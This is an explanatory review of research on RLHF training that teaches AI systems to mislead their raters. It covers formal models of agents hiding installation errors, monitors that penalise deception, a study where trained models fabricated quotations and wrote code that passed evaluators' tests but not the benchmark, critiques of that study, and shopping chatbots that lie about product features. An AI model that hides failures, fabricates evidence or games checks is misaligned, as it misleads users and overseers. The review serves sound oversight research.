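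With a 50% chance of success, the trusting rater's feedback trains the agent to hide errors, much like the simulated booking assistant in a later experiment. This is called deceptive inflation. The suspicious rater's feedback leads to the right policy, but only if the rater's probability that a quiet log conceals a failure, h, is above 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for concealment. Here r is 1, so the threshold is 83%. A rater who is 80% confident that a quiet log conceals a failure still rewards hiding, because a visible failure always scores −4, while a quiet log scores −5 at worst and might be innocent. If the penalty were 5, the threshold would fall to 50%.

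With a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but no level of suspicion in the rater makes it do so. Hiding errors always gets a better rating than stopping, because it leaves the same log as stopping when the installation fails and a better-looking one when it succeeds. If the rater is suspicious enough, the agent no longer hides errors, but it then attempts an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that it is concealing nothing. This overjustification lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5.

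### A log that is longer than the rater wants

In the matching example, the agent has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. Normal logging in this case records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no record. The agent can switch on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with output the rater does not want.

Measured from the point where Python is in place, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4, a failure −1 and stopping 0. With a 50% chance of success, the true average value is 2 for normal logging, 1.5 for verbose logging and 0 for stopping. A rater who sees a quiet log can't tell whether the agent succeeded or never tried. If the rater assigns probability t to success, they value the quiet log at 5t.

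A rater with t = 90% rates stopping 4.5, normal logging 1.75 and verbose logging 1.5, so the agent learns to do nothing and let the rater assume that it did the work. At t = 10% the ratings are 0.5, −0.25 and 1.5, so the agent learns to log verbosely, giving up half a point of true return to show the rater that it did the work. The agent switches from verbose logging to stopping when t rises above 30%. Normal logging, the best policy, never gets the top rating, because stopping produces the same quiet log without the risk of a visible failure.

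The two labels separate these cases less neatly than their names suggest. The agent that does nothing has not justified anything, but it also meets the definition of overjustification because the rater never underestimates it and its true return is lower.

Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on a simulated rater's choices and computed the best policy for each. The policy switched exactly where the formula predicts in the CUDA case, and with four exceptions in the NumPy case. These runs check the algebra, but they cannot show what real raters believe when a log shows no errors.

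### When knowing the rater's beliefs reveals the goal

In the NumPy example, a developer who knew exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log could recover the true goal. The value of a run is the sum of the values of its states, so the developer can work out what Python alone is worth from the rater's verdicts on three unambiguous logs (nothing installed, NumPy failed without Python, NumPy failed after Python). If the rater values the quiet log at 0.5 more than that and thinks a quiet success is 10% likely, a quiet success must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. For the rater who thinks it is 90% likely, the calculation is 4.5 / 0.9, which is also 5.

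In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the ratings reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the rater considers them equally likely, a true value of 11 for both leads to the same choices as −9 with normal logging and 31 with error messages off. A system that settled on −9 and 31 would hide errors even with a correct model of the rater's beliefs.

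The general result is that a return function G̃ fits all the rater's choices exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ is a difference that the rater's choices cannot reveal. G′ must come from some assignment of values to states, and its expected value under the rater's beliefs, Σ_s B(s | o) · G′(s), must be zero for every observation o. In the CUDA example, G′ is −20 for one kind of success and +20 for the other. If only G′ = 0 meets both conditions, the choices determine G up to a constant, which is all the developer needs to find the best policy.

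Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF produced a wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method produced the right one in three of them. It failed on a CUDA case with the ambiguity just described. The other CUDA case was ambiguous too, and they attributed the method's success there to luck. They also constructed a case in which some return functions that fit the rater's choices lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

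If a developer is slightly wrong about the rater's beliefs, the inferred goal will be only slightly wrong, as long as no ambiguity remains. The size of the error depends on the beliefs. A developer who mistakes a 10% belief in a quiet success for 12% would infer a value of 4.2 instead of 5, while one who mistakes 90% for 92% would infer 4.9 instead of 5.

A commenter on Lang's blog post pointed to a more basic limit. If two outcomes differ in value but look identical, no reward that depends only on the observation can make an agent prefer the better one. Lang agreed that this would be true even if the developer knew how the rater values every observation instead of learning it from comparisons. Some remedies therefore give raters more information. Developers can pay for a full inspection of some runs, or raters can wait for the outcome and judge an answer by what happened instead of what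 they predict will happen. Raters could also question the agent about what it did, but that requires solving the diamond vault problem.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem about the two failures allows B to be any set of probabilities, so the rater does not have to update beliefs rationally. It does assume that the rater chooses, with some noise, according to expected value. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not choose this way, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

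Approval equals benefit if the rater reasons perfectly and knows the agent's exact policy, but perfect reasoning alone does not guarantee this. A rater who knew that the agent hides every CUDA failure would value the quiet log at −5, and the rating of that policy would fall from 5.7 to its true value of 3.0. But raters rarely know how a model behaves, especially while training is still changing it.

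The assumption of no direct persuasion matters more for chatbots. In the model, what the rater sees depends on the state of the world, not on what the agent chooses to tell them. Lang and colleagues set aside cases such as an AI that manages somebody's money and falsely assures them that it is growing. If the CUDA agent could add a believable note that it had stopped after the drivers, it could reduce h to zero and raise the rating of hidden errors to 6.0. The text of a medical or financial answer shapes the reader's beliefs in this way, so the model probably understates the problem for advice.

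Unlike the theorem, the correction requires developers to know B. Beliefs differ between people, and nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events inside a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A developer who knows that the raters believed in the grasp can attribute their approval to the grasp rather than to the hand's position. This version also covers people who see everything but cannot judge it, such as a rater who reads an entire proof and wrongly thinks it correct.

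The developer can recover the goal if the rater's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. Suppose a rater gives a value of 7 to an answer they believe is long and correct, and 2 to one they believe is long but wrong, so correctness is worth 5. If the rater believed that every long answer was correct and every short one wrong, the developer could learn only what the two features are worth together.

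Lang and Forré also show that the developer need not know the rater's exact features. Another set of features is enough if it translates linearly into the rater's own, in a way that fits the rater's beliefs, and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest taking such features from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but present this as a preliminary proposal, not a tested method. Li and colleagues object to belief models on practical grounds, because a belief space that someone must specify by hand does not carry over to open-ended language.

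Even raters who can see the full log may not read it closely. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), comparisons made with limited attention can contain arbitrarily little information about what the rater would prefer after deliberation, and no method of analysis can recover the missing information. For example, a rater who picks the better of two answers 51% of the time produces labels that look as varied as anyone else's, but about 3,500 of these labels contain only as much information as one perfectly reliable label.

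### Withholding information for the person's benefit

Even an AI with the right goal can have reasons to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves this for an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants but has to learn what that is. The paper identifies three reasons why such an assistant might give the person less information than it could, even when giving more would take no extra effort.

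An assistant may hide information because it has no other way to communicate. If it knows that a program is unsafe but can't send messages, it could leave that program's output out of the log, and a person who knew this habit would read the gap as a warning. The assistant may also limit what people see to learn their preferences from what they then choose, although it doesn't need to do this if they can tell it their preferences. People may also make more mistakes when they have more information. Somebody who decides correctly 90% of the time from a summary and 70% of the time from the complete file is better off with the summary.

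Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though with more uncertainty. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies for the person and the assistant that avoids interference overall, but it may require the person to communicate in unnatural ways. An omission alone therefore does not show that an assistant has the wrong goal. Judging an omission requires knowing what people believe when they see that something is missing and how well they decide afterwards.

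### Adding a monitor that sees the full record

Li and colleagues try to remove the agent's incentive to deceive without modelling the rater's beliefs. They add a second AI, the monitor, that reads the full record of the agent's actions and reports any deception it finds. A verifier then scores the report: +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. The monitor receives this score as its reward, and the agent receives its usual rating minus λ times the score, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

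If the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from the rater's errors, then in every equilibrium the monitor reports correctly and the agent does not deceive. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success and a trusting rater, those errors add 2.7 points to the rating of the policy that hides failures. Half of the runs fail, so when c = 1, any λ above 5.4 satisfies the condition. An imperfect verifier also works if the penalties remain large enough and its average error on any report stays below c/2, which ensures that a correct report always scores higher than an incorrect one.

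In experiments with language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-play tasks, and by 15.3% and 39.8% at completing search and shopping tasks without deception. The gains persisted when a less capable model monitored a stronger one. It is harder to confirm that a real verifier meets the c/2 condition, because the condition applies to the worst case over all possible records and reports. The monitor must also have access to what the rater missed. A record of software commands can provide that, but a record of a medical conversation does not include what later happened to the patient.

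## Experiments on convincing but wrong answers

In the formal model, raters misjudge the agent because they cannot see what it did. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people who have what they need to check them, but not enough time. They trained language models with RLHF, paid evaluators to judge answers from before and after the training, and compared the verdicts with the known correct ones. The study took 150 hours of human judging, and they call it the first systematic one of its kind.

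### Two tasks and three training signals

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. For each question, three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all of that problem's tests.

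A computer can therefore measure true quality, R\*, in both tasks, but the main experiments did not train on it. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues built two reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 examples of people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, from an earlier study. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and pick the better answer.

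The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule instead. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. In training, the researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The rule's results correlated with the human evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49.

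The reading model was Llama 2 and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters. Both first learned to imitate sample answers, which produced the "before" versions. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trained them to increase their reward.

### The evaluators and their pay

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They kept 35 after a training phase, dropping those who did badly and especially those who blindly agreed with the model. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the whole passage. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of the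 model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Each evaluator chose one of five levels of confidence that the answer was correct, from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. A programmer earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75% confidence, and $2 for "unsure". A wrong verdict earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence.

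The scheme rewarded overconfidence as well as correct verdicts. A programmer who was 60% sure would earn $5.80 on average by claiming to be certain, $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

### More approval without more correct answers

The table compares the models before and after RLHF, with changes in percentage points.

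| Training signal | Change in approval | Change in correctness | Wrong verdicts by evaluators | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | little or none | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | little or none | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

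The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it failed. Evaluators guessing at random between the two options would have been wrong half the time. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, although some of these errors may come from counting "unsure" as a rejection.

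The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific reading setup, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators don't account for the result. The increases were statistically significant in all three, but only barely in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators. People also tried at least as hard with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

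Readers also approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence, even though the pay scheme favoured claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues suspect the programmers knew how hard it is to be sure a program has no bugs.

### What the models learned to do

One reading question asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would do. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds. The untrained version gave a general argument about subscriptions and fees. The trained version presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and a gain of $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. An evaluator agreed, citing the "statistics in the article". Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. Even if genuine, it would not have supported the answer, because the figures concern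 national economies, not publishers' income.

The untrained model also invented evidence, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators found the trained model's more convincing. The trained model was also better at selecting real evidence. Asked about a story, it argued that a people called the Belphins were aliens, not robots, and backed this wrong answer with lines that a reader could find in the text. An evaluator wrote that it "provides the evidence needed".

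Training also made the arguments more consistent. In one case the untrained model explained at length why answer A was right and then defended B, and this contradiction revealed that something was wrong. The trained model argued for the same wrong answer throughout. It still made errors in reasoning about causes, but evaluators recognised them less often.

In programming, the trained model became good at passing the tests that evaluators would think of. An evaluator wrote four tests for one of its programs, saw it pass them, and declared it correct with 100% confidence, but the program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the first test the evaluator tried.

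The trained model's programs were also harder to read. In one problem, the program had to determine whether the numbers in a list, each 1 or −1, could be rearranged so that a given stretch added up to zero. The untrained model put its logic in a short, separate function that checked only the two ends of the stretch, so evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops without a separate function. Its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, but evaluators had trouble following it, relied on their own tests and approved it. Across the incorrect programs, training led to fewer helper functions and more complex code. It also removed some of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

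### Training on the true reward

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on R\*, rewarding an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. People then evaluated the answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain why the errors were so convincing.

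In the reading task, the model became more accurate, but evaluators did not approve of its answers more often. Training did not reward it for arguing well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the less accurate model. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the answers were correct.

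### Intended and unintended misleading

Critics could dismiss many earlier demonstrations of misleading AI because the researchers had steered the model towards misleading people. Some told a model to deceive people subtly, some trained it on examples of harmful behaviour, and others designed rewards that encouraged cheating. Wen and colleagues call the result intended sophistry. They contrast it with unintended sophistry, which develops without anyone requesting or rewarding deception as such.

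The distinction matters for detection. In one of the earlier studies, researchers built a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. They could catch it with a simple probe, which reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The researchers recorded the activations when an assistant answered "yes" when asked whether it was helpful, and again when it answered "no". The difference between the two gave them a direction, and they measured how far the activations for each program lay along it. The probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, so it would nearly always rate a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one.

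Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to the probe and tried many settings. On their own RLHF-trained programming model, even the best version did little better than guessing.

A likely reason is that the trigger switches the sleeper agent between two modes, and a probe can detect which mode it is in without assessing the program. A model trained to pass simple tests has no such switch. It writes good and bad programs in the same way, and may have no internal record of its errors for a probe to find. Other types of probe may succeed where this one failed, but success on planted flaws is poor evidence that a detector will find flaws nobody planted.

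### The passages the model could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the study and found problems in its code. During training, the code cut the reading passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Chandna and colleagues estimated that in 86% to 88% of cases the shortened passage did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's answer, without the passage.

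The model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check it. The model could only guess and argue well for its guess. The missing text may also explain the invented quotations, since a model given a tenth of an article has little real evidence to quote. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

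Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% in the original setup.

They also tried the new model and prompts with the passages cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore seems to depend on the particular model or prompt, and they did not test which. They tested only one of the three setups because their computing power was limited. They also did not repeat the human evaluation.

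The longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, and that they never prompted or trained the models to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded them for it. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters can't check a long article in limited time. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on full-length ones. They regard intention as a matter of degree and stand by the label "unintended".

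The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Raters often judge answers without reading the sources, and a reward model without the passage crudely imitates them. But a developer who wants correct answers would be unlikely to hide the passage from the model that has to give them, and the original paper does not mention that this happened. A commenter on the critique objected that the paper presents its training as standard practice, and that later papers have cited it as a natural example of misalignment.

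On the reading task, the study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF raises approval without raising correctness, because correctness had little room to rise. Accuracy did increase when Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers, so some improvement was possible. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model may have picked up clues from the wording of the answer options.

The critique does not overturn the human verdicts, because the evaluators had the whole passage and approved wrong answers far more often after the training than before. The facts could not be checked when the reward was assigned, and training on that reward taught the model to mislead people who could have checked them if they had been given more than three minutes. The experiment does not show how often real training comes close to these conditions, but real training probably does so most often where raters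 judge an answer without its sources.

Nobody has measured how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors are. Chandna and colleagues checked whether accuracy fell while the reward rose, and a model can pass that test even if its wrong answers become more persuasive. Higher accuracy still limits the harm, because it leaves fewer wrong answers for people to approve. Suppose the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2% in the repaired setup, as it did in the original. Out of every 100 answers, people would have approved 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and 20 of the 28 wrong ones afterwards.

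### Simple tests, short time limits and small models

This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues point out that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be a more innocent explanation for why the programs were hard to read. They would still be "somewhat surprised" if these issues accounted for most of the effect.

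A more serious reservation is that the reward was based on only two simple tests. Wen and colleagues chose them because evaluators also use simple tests, so a model that learned to pass them was always likely to pass the evaluators' tests too. The experiment therefore represents training on hurried human checks reasonably well. It is weaker evidence about coding models whose developers reward them for passing a large set of tests, and the run with the true reward suggests that the problem is much smaller for those models.

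The evaluators had three minutes, but most people would need about fifteen to read 3,700 words. Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong about 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues note that public ratings of chatbots often come from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on them. Three minutes therefore seems generous compared with the time those raters take, but too short for someone making an important decision. The study did not vary the time or the evaluators' expertise, so it can't show how quickly the effect would shrink with more of either.

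Larger models could lead people to approve fewer wrong answers or more of them. A more capable model gives fewer wrong answers, but it may make the remaining ones more convincing. Only a new human study could show which effect is larger, and nobody seems to have published one with models from 2025 or 2026.

### Repeating the experiment with AI judges

Several studies from 2026 replaced the human evaluator with an AI judge that, like a human rater, had no answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers. Training made the model more likely to give the answers it had accepted and less likely to give those it had rejected. Zhou also suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low.

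After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 65% to 91%. Other companies' models that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers afterwards. Their rates rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's overestimate did not grow.

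As in the formal model, the gap between acceptance and accuracy equals the judge's overestimation minus its underestimation, so the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. At 21% accuracy, the limit was 79 points, and Zhou measured a gap of 73.5. When the model could write out its reasoning, accuracy before training was 84%, so the limit was 16 points, and the gap was 8.6. The repaired reading experiment fits this pattern, because misleading answers gain the most approval where the model is usually wrong. In the run with written reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

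A judge can accept answers that contain even simple errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a word problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge in the study accepted the answer. Late in training, that judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the weaker judges accepted between 76% and 99%.

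A stricter judge rewards fewer wrong answers, but models trained with it also decline more questions they could answer correctly. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models trained with four different judges at their default settings learned between 7 and 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because the judge had rewarded them. A much stricter setting reduced this to about one, but the models then declined many new questions they could have answered correctly, between 20 and 44 out of every 100.

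Zhou found that a better remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it could see the proposed answer and was told to recompute the solution. The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, as this one could about 93% of the time. The evaluators in the reading task lacked that ability because they couldn't finish the passage in the three minutes they had.

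## Experiments on buying advice

In the reading and programming experiments, people judged answers without acting on them. People who ask for advice usually do act on it, and may approve of it before finding out that it led to a bad decision. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025; published in a conference volume in July 2026) trained chatbots to give shopping advice and measured both how satisfied shoppers were and how good their purchases turned out to be. The study is probably the most direct test of whether training on approval produces advice that leads to bad choices. It also proposes a remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters learn what came of the advice before they rate it.

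### Foresight value and hindsight value

A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation doesn't yet know whether the product is any good, so the rating depends on a prediction. The foresight value is what the user expects their choice to be worth after the conversation, and the hindsight value is what the choice turns out to be worth. Without the time steps in the original definitions, the two are

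foresight value = Σ_s b(s) · U(s, a)

hindsight value = Σ_s p(s) · U(s, a)

Here a is the shopper's choice, s is a possible state of the world (for example, that this television has 8K resolution), and U(s, a) is what the choice is worth in that state. b(s) is the probability the shopper assigns to s after the conversation, and p(s) is a probability from a source that the conversation cannot influence. If somebody inspects the television, p(s) is 1 for the true state and 0 for all others.

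A chatbot can raise the foresight value by helping the shopper make a better choice, which changes a, or by making the shopper more optimistic about a choice, which changes b. Optimism alone does not raise the hindsight value, and may lower it by leading the shopper to buy the wrong product. The chatbot can make the shopper more optimistic even when the shop has nothing suitable to sell. These shoppers have read the whole conversation but misjudge what will happen next, unlike raters with a partial view, who misjudge an agent because they cannot see what it did.

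### The simulated shop

The shop sells ten types of product, including televisions, laptops and refrigerators, and each type has eight features. A product's description gives each feature a desirable value, an undesirable value, or "not specified", so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions per type. In each conversation, the shopper has three options and one firm requirement. The chatbot sees a table of the features and prices, but the shopper never sees the features and sees the prices only in some versions.

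Benefit in this study is a score that Liang and colleagues call true utility:

- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- −1 if the product fails the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

Suppose a shopper wants 8K resolution and none of the three televisions has it. If the chatbot answers honestly, the shopper leaves without buying and scores 0. If the chatbot claims that one of the sets has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The purchase actually scores −1, because the set doesn't have 8K.

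In another conversation, two TVs have 8K resolution, one at $400 and one at $800. If the chatbot says that only the $800 TV is suitable, a shopper who believes this buys it and expects a score of 1, but gets 400/800 = 0.5.

| Televisions on offer | Chatbot's answer | Shopper's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None has 8K | "None has 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
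| None has 8K | "This one has 8K" | Buys it | 0.8 | −1 |
| Two have 8K, at $400 and $800 | "Both have 8K" | Buys the $400 set | 1 | 1 |
| Two have 8K, at $400 and $800 | "Only the $800 set has 8K" | Buys the $800 set | 1 | 0.5 |

The lie about resolution earns a higher rating than the truth, so training on immediate ratings rewards it. The lie about the cheaper set earns the same rating as the truth, so such training neither encourages nor discourages it.

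The language model Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, played the shopper. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided whether to buy, and said which store's service it preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for training in each setting. The chatbots were Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3, with 8 billion. The researchers trained them with PPO, the algorithm from the reading experiment, and with DPO, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

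### Training on immediate ratings

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell sharply. The table shows the final results for Llama 2, with satisfaction converted from a five-point scale to a range from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| PPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
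| DPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 corresponds to about 4.9 out of 5. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought a product that failed their requirement and would have scored higher by leaving immediately.

PPO did significantly more damage than DPO, and the same pattern appeared with Llama 3 in the shop. A plausible reason is that PPO has the chatbot produce new answers throughout training and rewards those the reward model scores highly, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

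In one conversation, a shopper wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Two of the three sets could, at $1,807 and $1,475. The table did not specify whether the third, at $953, could. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that all three could, and the shopper bought the $953 set. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that the $953 set's 3D capability was not specified and recommended the $1,475 set.

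Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The restaurants had features such as fresh fish or a vegan menu, and the courses had ones such as certificates or access to a mentor. In both settings, immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility. Each setting offers three options with eight hidden features and uses the same scoring rule, so these results show that the effect does not depend on the product, but they are weaker evidence about advice with a different structure.

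The shop also makes it unusually easy for a dishonest chatbot to earn high ratings. The simulated shopper can't check a claim before rating it, doesn't come back to complain, and reads no reviews by earlier customers. The chatbots were also trained only on ratings, while large developers typically combine ratings with checks for accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how chatbots behave when they are trained for approval and nothing else keeps them truthful, and this behavior may be much worse than that of a commercial assistant.

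### Rating the advice after its outcome

The remedy is to collect the rating later. After the shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a language model called the world model simulates the outcome and reports whether the product meets the requirement. The shopper then rates the service. Real people could wait for a real delivery instead, but this would be slow, and it would be unethical to let someone suffer the consequences of bad medical or financial advice just to collect a rating.

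With partial hindsight, the shopper learns only about the product they bought, while with oracle hindsight they receive the full set of information. Partial hindsight was enough to raise Llama 2's utility from −0.71 to 0.18 with PPO, and satisfaction and utility now rose together during training. The average of 0.18 is still far below the maximum of 1, but a shopper cannot reach that maximum when the shop has no suitable product.

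Partial hindsight cannot reveal a better product that the chatbot concealed. Liang and colleagues present a failure in which a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said the $950 model was "the only option that meets your requirement", and the shopper bought it. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the statement is also false. The purchase still scores 770/950 = 0.81, and on delivery the shopper would find the adjustable racks and have no reason to lower the rating.

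They also prove a result about how much of the future the rater needs to see. Suppose that each step's value lies within a range of width R, and that each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. Hindsight over N steps then misjudges the difference between two pieces of advice by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 9 without hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and about 0.05 with 50. In the shop, a single step reveals whether the television has 8K resolution, but a poor choice of pension may take decades to show, so a rater who saw only the first year could still approve of it. The theorem assumes that the outcomes shown to the rater are correct, so it does not cover mistakes in the simulation.

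### Mistakes in the simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues also argue that mistakes in the world model make the ratings less accurate but give the chatbot no incentive to describe a purchase more favorably. The world model's input does not include the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can change the predicted outcome of a given purchase.

This is right about the chatbot's claims, but the chatbot also influences what the shopper buys. Suppose the shop has no 8K television, but the world model wrongly gives one of the sets a 30% chance of having 8K. If the shopper buys that set, the average simulated value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, however well the chatbot described it. Leaving the shop scores 0, so training still favours honesty. But if the world model puts the chance at 60%, the simulated value is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and training rewards the chatbot for talking the shopper into a useless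 purchase.

A chatbot could therefore learn to steer shoppers towards products that the world model overrates. This can happen only if the model's mistakes follow a pattern, such as predicting that expensive sets have every feature, because a chatbot cannot anticipate random mistakes. The risk also grows with the number of options, as in Armstrong's argument about siren worlds.

The rater still reads the conversation, so the rating reflects it as well as the outcome. Charm or flattery could therefore still earn some approval, although it would have to make up for a visibly disappointing outcome.

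Liang and colleagues tested a weaker world model by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 they were training. With PPO, the smaller world model gave a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger one, and a satisfaction of 0.49, compared with 0.41. The loss of utility is small and not much larger than the margins of error. So the remedy still works with a mediocre simulator in this shop, where the simulator only has to predict whether one product has one feature. Predicting the consequences of advice about an illness or a career is much harder, and the mistakes may not be random.

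### Effects outside the shop

Liang and colleagues also gave the shop-trained Llama 3 models tests unrelated to shopping. In one, HaluEval, the model judges whether a text contains made-up information, so guessing gets 50% right.

| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before this training | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| After immediate ratings | 50% | 57% | 51% |
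| After ratings with hindsight | 58% | 62% | 60% |

In a test of judgements about uses of private information, the correlation between the model's judgements and people's was 0.615 before training. It fell to 0.603 when the model was trained on immediate ratings, but rose to 0.664 when it was trained on ratings made with hindsight. The hindsight-trained model also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from models.

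Learning to please shoppers evidently affected more than the chatbot's answers about televisions. But hindsight raised HaluEval scores by only one to four points, and the starting model scored close to chance. HaluEval measures whether a model recognises false statements, and a model could get better at this without becoming more honest with users.

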